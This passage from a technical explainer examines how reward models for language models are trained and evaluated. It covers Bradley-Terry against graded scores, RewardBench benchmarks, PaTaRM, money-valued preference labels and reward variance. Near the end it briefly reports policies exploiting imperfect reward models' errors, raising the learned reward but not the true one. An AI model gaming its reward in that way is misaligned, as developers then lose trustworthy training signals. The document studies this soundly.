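This result is weaker evidence for scores than it appears, because the Bradley-Terry models were suspiciously bad. Many scored between 55% and 62%, when guessing gives 50%. The researchers report that Bradley-Terry training overfitted more and was less stable. They used the plain loss, which ignores strength of preference, and they picked the final version of each model by its accuracy on a validation set of only about 350 pairs. In the PaTaRM experiments described below, a different 8-billion-parameter model reached 86.3% after Bradley-Terry training on a larger dataset, so models of this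 size can learn from comparisons.

The paper's own figures don't support its suggestion that the gap shrinks for stronger models. The model with the best regression score, gemma-2-9b-it, has an above-average gap of 15.8 points, and the largest model, Falcon3-10B, has the largest gap, 28.2 points. The three models that did better with Bradley-Terry include two of the smallest. The paper also suggests that the gap might vanish at 70 billion parameters, as in NVIDIA's results.

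A more cautious reading is that graded scores are easier to train on when the dataset is small. Each score gives the network a fixed target for one response. A network trained on fewer than 7,000 binary verdicts can push apart the rewards within the pairs it has seen without learning much that applies to other pairs. This is a good reason to prefer regression for a dataset of this size, but it doesn't show that the scores contained more information.

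### What replaced RewardBench

In NVIDIA's follow-up paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) abandoned RewardBench. They call it no longer relevant for the best reward models, since top scores exceed 95% and superficial features reveal some of the right answers. For example, the final answer is formatted differently in correct and incorrect solutions to its mathematics problems. GPT-4 also chose the right answers for part of the hard chat category, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments. NVIDIA's best model of 2024 trailed a rival by at most 2.2 points where people chose the right answers, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 did.

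The new dataset has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor, and covers programming, science and 13 languages besides English. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers, compared with 70.1% for the best earlier model. However, the dataset can't be used to repeat the matched test, because annotators only compared responses, using the same six levels of preference strength as before, and did not score them individually.

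*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs with sets of four responses, only one of which is correct in most categories. Guessing scores 25%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on the original benchmark and 75.8% on this one. Part of the drop comes from the format, because a model that is right on 93.8% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the correct answer above three wrong ones only 82.5% of the time. The best model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Papers from 2026 still report results on the original RewardBench, but a score in the low nineties there is no longer exceptional.

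One category of RewardBench 2 tests the size of score differences as well as the order of the answers. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. A reward model does well if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Annotators who must always pick a winner give a reward model no direct evidence that "red" and "green" are equally good. This category would therefore be a better test of ties and graded scores than RewardBench was, but neither matched study used it.

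A higher score on any of these benchmarks doesn't guarantee a better language model. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores correlated well with best-of-n results but were less reliable for reinforcement learning, where results could get much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the models' performance in use. The rank correlations were 0.09 to 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.03 to 0.37 for reinforcement learning. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six models, which is too few to distinguish 0.37 from zero. The training algorithm can also matter far more than a point or two of reward accuracy. With the same NVIDIA reward model, one reinforcement learning algorithm reached 58.6% on the Arena Hard benchmark and another 85.0%.

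### Reward models that write before they judge

A *generative reward model* writes an assessment in words and then gives a score or names a winner. The NVIDIA team tried this using annotators' written reasons. A model trained to write a justification and then pick the better response reached 88.1% on RewardBench, and one trained to name the winner without explaining reached 90.0%. Both did worse than every model in the table above that outputs a single number. The researchers had only about 6,600 examples, in free-form prose, and caution that other data could change the result.

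Generative reward models that compare two responses are awkward to use in reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each response. Those that score one response at a time avoid this problem, but developers usually train them on graded scores. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single-response scorer on comparisons instead.

Their model sees one response at a time. It writes criteria suited to the prompt, assesses the response against them and gives a score out of 10. During training it does this several times for the chosen response and several times for the rejected one. Each written assessment then earns a reward of its own. If $s_i^c$ is the score in the $i$-th assessment of the chosen response and $\bar s^r$ is the rejected response's average score, the assessment earns

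$$\mathbb 1[s_i^c>\bar s^r]\; f(s_i^c-\bar s^r),$$

where $f$ is 1.2 for a lead of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one. An assessment of the rejected response earns the same amounts for scoring below the chosen response's average.

Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7 and 5, and the rejected one gets 6, 5 and 4, which average 5. The three assessments of the chosen response receive rewards of 1.4, 1.2 and 0. Reinforcement learning then makes assessments like the 8 more likely and those like the 5 less likely, although nobody has specified the right score.

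Adding a point to all six scores would leave these rewards unchanged, so the comparisons still don't determine the level. The model learned the level before reinforcement learning, when it was trained to imitate assessments by Qwen2.5-72B, a larger language model that had scored the responses in 17,817 pairs. The method therefore avoids collecting scores from people, but it does use graded scores from an AI system. During the later training on comparisons, the smaller model's average score for rejected responses fell from 4.5 to 2.0. As Jian and colleagues point out, scores didn't drift upwards without limit, but a 4 no longer meant the same thing at the end of training as at the start.

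The researchers also trained Bradley-Terry models on the same comparisons, starting from the same Qwen3 language models.

| Reward model | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 14B | RM-Bench, 8B | RM-Bench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without further training | 78.1 | 81.9 | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Bradley-Terry | 86.3 | 89.9 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| PaTaRM, scoring one response | 84.3 | 87.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| PaTaRM, comparing two responses | 87.0 | 89.7 | 81.9 | 82.8 |

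Bradley-Terry did better than PaTaRM's scores on RewardBench but much worse on RM-Bench. Qwen3 with no further training matched or beat the Bradley-Terry models on RM-Bench, so a good part of PaTaRM's lead there probably comes from writing an assessment. In best-of-8 sampling, PaTaRM picked better answers than its Bradley-Terry counterpart in 18 of 20 combinations of model size, answer source and evaluation. Most differences were small when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, but when the much weaker Qwen3-4B wrote them, the win rate of PaTaRM's picks on AlpacaEval was about 5 points higher.

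PaTaRM also led in reinforcement learning, but that experiment compared it with a published Skywork model that had a different starting model and different training data. As in most comparisons of published models, those differences could explain the result.

Jian and colleagues also claim that PaTaRM is robust to wrong labels. When they reversed half the training labels at random, Bradley-Terry fell to chance level, while PaTaRM's accuracy dropped and then recovered. Labels reversed this way contain no information about which response is better, so PaTaRM can't have learned from them and must have kept what it had learned earlier, as the researchers partly acknowledge. This robustness is useful if a dataset is very noisy, but it is not evidence that PaTaRM learns more from each comparison.

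The last two rows of the table come from the same trained models. PaTaRM was trained only to score single responses, but it was 2.5 to 3.2 points more accurate when it saw both responses and picked one. These gains are several times the variation between repeated runs, and are fairly clean evidence that comparing helps an AI judge rank responses, even one trained only to score.

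## When does a reward model need more than the order?

Most reward-model benchmarks only check whether the better response gets the higher reward. Some uses of a reward model need only the correct order, but others also depend on the sizes of the rewards.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether a kind of data is sufficient for a given use. The remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward function that would fit unlimited data of that kind leads to the same decision as the true reward.

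| Use | What the rewards must get right | Changes that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of n responses to one prompt | The order within each prompt | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt |
| Maximize average reward | Distances, on one scale for all prompts | One multiplier for all prompts, and a separate constant for each prompt |
| Decide whether a response is good enough | The level | One increasing transformation for all prompts, if the threshold moves with it |

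The constants are harmless in the second row because a policy's probabilities add up to 1. If we add $c(x)$ to every reward for prompt $x$, the average reward on that prompt rises by exactly $c(x)$ for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying one prompt's rewards by 10 does change the ranking, because that prompt then counts ten times as much. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when

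$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x),$$

with the same positive $a$ for every prompt. When training includes a Kullback-Leibler penalty, multiplying the rewards by $a$ has the same effect as dividing the strength of the penalty by $a$.

Some training algorithms discard the common scale anyway. In its original form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts the average reward for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation. With two sampled responses per prompt, a reward gap of 100 then has the same effect as a gap of 0.2.

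A developer who filters training data needs to know whether each response is good enough, but not how much better one response is than another. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't show whether a response is good enough, because adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt would fit the comparisons equally well.

### Two developers with the same comparisons

Whitfill and Slocum give a short proof that no algorithm can always find the model a developer prefers using only plain comparisons of responses to the same prompt.

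The earlier choice was between a model that removes a dangerous medical error and a model that gives slightly nicer answers to two other prompts. A developer who runs a health service values the medical fix at 100 and each nicer answer at 0.2, and so prefers the first model by 100 to 0.4. Another developer, who sells a tool for novelists who ask medical questions only for their plots, values the medical fix at 0.3 and each nicer answer at 0.2, and so prefers the second model by 0.4 to 0.3.

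Both developers would label all three pairs of responses the same way. An algorithm that uses only the labels therefore returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model. More labels would not help, because the two datasets would still be identical.

The theorem assumes that the developer's preferences between models satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which guarantee that the developer ranks models by the average of some reward. It concerns a single developer's preferences, so it does not involve disagreement between judges.

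The proof also depends on a trade-off between the improvements. If a third model made all three, both developers would choose it, and the comparisons would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum tried to show that trade-offs are common by tracking 100 validation examples while training a language model with DPO. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. This is only suggestive evidence of trade-offs, because overfitting can also raise the loss on individual examples, and the loss can rise without reversing the order of the two responses.

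The Kullback-Leibler penalty is a better reason to expect trade-offs. Suppose the original model writes a good and a bad response to each prompt equally often, and the penalty has strength 1. For a reward gap of $g$, the best policy writes the good response with probability $\sigma(g)$. With the health service's values, that is practically 100% for the medical prompt and 55% for each of the others. If a reward model has the right order but makes every gap equal to 1, the policy writes the good response 73% of the time on all three prompts, so it makes the dangerous medical error in 27% of its answers to the medical prompt.

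The theorem doesn't rule out every kind of comparison. Skalse and colleagues point out that comparisons between *lotteries*, which are random draws from several outcomes, do reveal distances. Suppose the worst response has quality 1 and the best has quality 9, so a coin flip between them is worth 5 on average. Someone should choose the middle response over the coin flip if that response has quality 8, but not if it has quality 2. Similarly, a developer can make a plain comparison between two whole models, and the answer depends on how the developer weighs one prompt against another. But such questions are hard, and Whitfill and Slocum think a labeler might need weeks to choose between two chatbots.

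### Do noisy choices reveal importance?

The proof assumes labels without noise. Inconsistent judgments can reveal distances, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the two developers' datasets could differ. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

One objection is that judges' error rates measure how easy it is to tell two responses apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare an obvious spelling mistake with dangerously wrong medical advice. Judges might notice either one 99% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model would then give both pairs of responses the same reward gap of 4.6.

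Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, raise a related problem. Suppose judges choose response $i$ over response $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, where $u$ is a response's true value. A response worth 2 then beats one worth 1 in two thirds of comparisons, and a response worth 100 beats one worth 50 equally often. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices perfectly, but its rewards are the logarithms of the values, so it learns a gap of 0.69 in both cases, although the true gaps are 1 and 50. The comparisons alone can't show whether the learned rewards are the values or their logarithms.

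Whitfill and Slocum also object that most datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, although a reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs. *ResponseRank* measures how closely the sizes of the learned gaps between responses match the true sizes, ignoring which response is ahead. It reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can learn a good deal about the size of these gaps from plain comparisons. The more serious problem is that the gaps the model learns may be the wrong ones.

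### How much can a developer lose?

Zhao and colleagues quantify the possible loss. They treat a language model as a fixed set of $m$ strategies, and training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. The model can't distinguish every prompt from the others, so it has to use some strategies for whole groups of prompts.

For example, suppose a chatbot can either answer mathematics questions directly or check its work repeatedly, but has no way to identify the hard questions in advance. On nine questions out of ten, both answers are right and the direct one is slightly nicer, which is worth 1 point. On the tenth, only the checked answer is right, which is worth 20 points. The direct strategy wins 90% of comparisons, but checking is better overall because it gains 20 points on the hard question and loses only 9 on the rest. The arithmetic resembles that of the Pell Grant example, but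 the variation is across questions instead of users, so the problem arises even if all judges agree.

The paper's main theorem says that for every algorithm that learns from comparisons, there are some values for which the best achievable average value is larger than what the algorithm achieves by a factor of order $\sqrt m$. This holds with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided that there are far more prompts than strategies or internal categories. If judges choose with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, the worst-case factor grows like $m$. (The larger factor doesn't mean that noise hurts, because the first theorem also holds under a restriction on the values that the second one drops.)

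These worst cases don't predict the typical loss. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) emphasizes that a policy learned from comparisons can come close to the best average value, even though no method can guarantee the exact optimum. It reports that Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee when judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the problem in AI judgments. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they gave Gemini 2.0 Pro two correct answers, one that revised earlier steps and one that didn't, and asked which was better. It usually preferred the answer without revisions. Training on these labels would discourage revision, which helps on hard problems. But the preference is reasonable when both answers are correct, and a real dataset would also contain pairs in which only the answer with revisions is correct. The researchers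 didn't train a model on either kind of pair.

In theory, a little information about how strong preferences are can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor, using a number of questions about values that grows only like $\log^2 m$. But the original voting result counts questions per voter, and prompts take the place of voters here, so every prompt would need some questions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) suggests asking only whether a preference is strong or weak, which people find easier than stating a value. Many datasets already contain such answers.

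### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is the graded comparison in money described earlier, in which labelers state the most they would pay for the better response. They prove that if the amounts equal the true differences in value and cover every pair, training on them produces the developer's preferred model.

Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgments on prompts from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. They reported that stating an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. One labeler valued a proper answer about data structures at 6.34 over a spreadsheet error message. A slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was valued at only 0.13.

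Each training example had a single labeler, and labelers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small separate set. Some labelers stated values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money, and the dataset combines both.

Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found stated amounts like these don't differ greatly from real payments. If labelers exaggerated every amount by the same factor, it would do no harm, because the ranking of models wouldn't change. It would matter if they exaggerated more for safety than for style, perhaps to appear responsible. Labelers also don't bear the consequences of a bad medical answer to someone else's question.

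The paper argues that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. This argument fails because the model assumes logistic noise in judgments of a given pair but doesn't predict how the gaps vary across pairs.

The researchers tested whether the amounts help by comparing ordinary DPO with a version that fits the amounts by squared error. In their cleanest experiment, each method chose between two imaginary models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers compared the responses to each prompt, stated amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, the version with amounts chose the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

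Training in this experiment adjusted only one number, the weight on one model against the other, so ordinary DPO favors the model that wins more prompts, and the other version favors the model with the larger total amount. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that labelers were indifferent in 12 of these and preferred the model with the larger total in 32 of the other 36. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about trade-offs that win counts omit.

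The study is weaker evidence about real training. The same people supplied the amounts and the overall preferences, so they may have chosen a model by adding up the amounts they had just stated. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising. Counting wins was already right in five out of six cases.

A second experiment used a reward model instead of people to label the responses. Ordinary DPO learned which response had the higher reward, while the new version learned the exact difference. The new version's responses earned 50% more reward on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that their method would do better even with a tenth as much data. Judging by the step counts, the figure is about a seventh, and it applies only to labels without noise, which human labelers can't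 provide.

The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the human amounts.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with labelers on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

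The pattern fits the theory, since the amounts helped most on the pairs that labelers cared about and hurt on style. But both models agreed with labelers barely more often than a coin flip. The paper reports no error bars for Arena-Hard, but if it used the standard 500 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference could be due to chance.

The penalty for drifting from the original model mattered more than the labels. With a weaker penalty, agreement on new pairs was 50% for ordinary DPO and 65% for the version with amounts. With a stronger penalty, both fell to 34%, far below chance. The paper describes this as robustness because the version with amounts never did worse than ordinary DPO, but the swings suggest that training was unreliable.

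All three experiments used ordinary DPO as the baseline, so they don't show that money works better than asking whether a response is "slightly better" or "much better" and using that answer in a margin or scaled loss.

### The case that order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. Their argument holds when the policy is free to produce the best response to every prompt.

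Zhang and Ranganath (2025) reach a similar result in *Preference learning made easy* by asking how to evaluate a language model using only comparison data. They require an evaluation to give a higher value to a response that wins more often, and to weight prompts and responses by how frequently they occur. They prove that the only evaluations that meet both requirements are averages of $h(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of beating a response from some reference model and $h$ is an increasing function. If $h(p)=p$, this average is the ordinary win rate. If $h$ is the log-odds and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, it is the average reward, apart from a constant.

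Under Bradley-Terry, the best policy is the same for every choice of $h$: it writes the highest-reward response to each prompt, and it also has the highest win rate against every opponent. But if the policy can't do that, the choice of $h$ matters. Suppose one model beats the reference model 99.9% of the time on one prompt and 50% on another, while a second model beats it 80% of the time on both. The second model has the higher average win rate (80% against 75%), but the first has the higher average log-odds (3.45 against 1.39). The comparisons give no reason to prefer either measure.

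Zhang and Ranganath's result is compatible with Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. Zhang and Ranganath show that a developer who relies on comparisons alone has to accept some version of win rate as the measure. In the medical example, win rate picks the model with the nicer style, so a developer who considers the medical error more important needs information from another source.

### Equal accuracy, unequal speed

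The distances between rewards can matter even when their order would eventually lead to the right policy, because training runs for a limited time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies *reward variance*, the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to the same prompt. Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards. If all likely responses have nearly the same reward, the policy changes slowly.

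Let $V$ be the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$V^{-1/3}.$$

Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 have a variance of 0.167, while rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 have a variance of 0.000067. The order is the same, but the lower bound on training time is about 14 times as high in the second case. Multiplying all rewards by a constant would also raise the variance, so the researchers put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. A model can still have low variance on that scale if it separates responses the policy rarely writes but gives similar rewards to those the policy writes often.

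The paper proves that when a policy can adjust the probability of every response separately, training it with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow in cases where training with a very inaccurate one is fast. For best-of-n sampling, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

In the main experiment, the researchers used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its comparisons, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a version of the true reward that kept the order but compressed the gaps. The table shows three of the five trained models and both versions of the true reward.

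| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, gaps compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, improved much more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate reward models. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, its true reward rose faster with one of the trained reward models than with the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed, as the policy exploited their errors.

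After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative sign doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and it produced the largest increase in its own reward but not in the true reward.

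The best reward model also differed between policies, because reward variance depends on which responses a policy tends to write. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well than those of best-of-n sampling. A developer could speed up training by widening the reward gaps between a policy's likely responses without changing their order within each prompt. But widening the gaps more on some prompts than on others would change how the policy trades off performance on one prompt against another.
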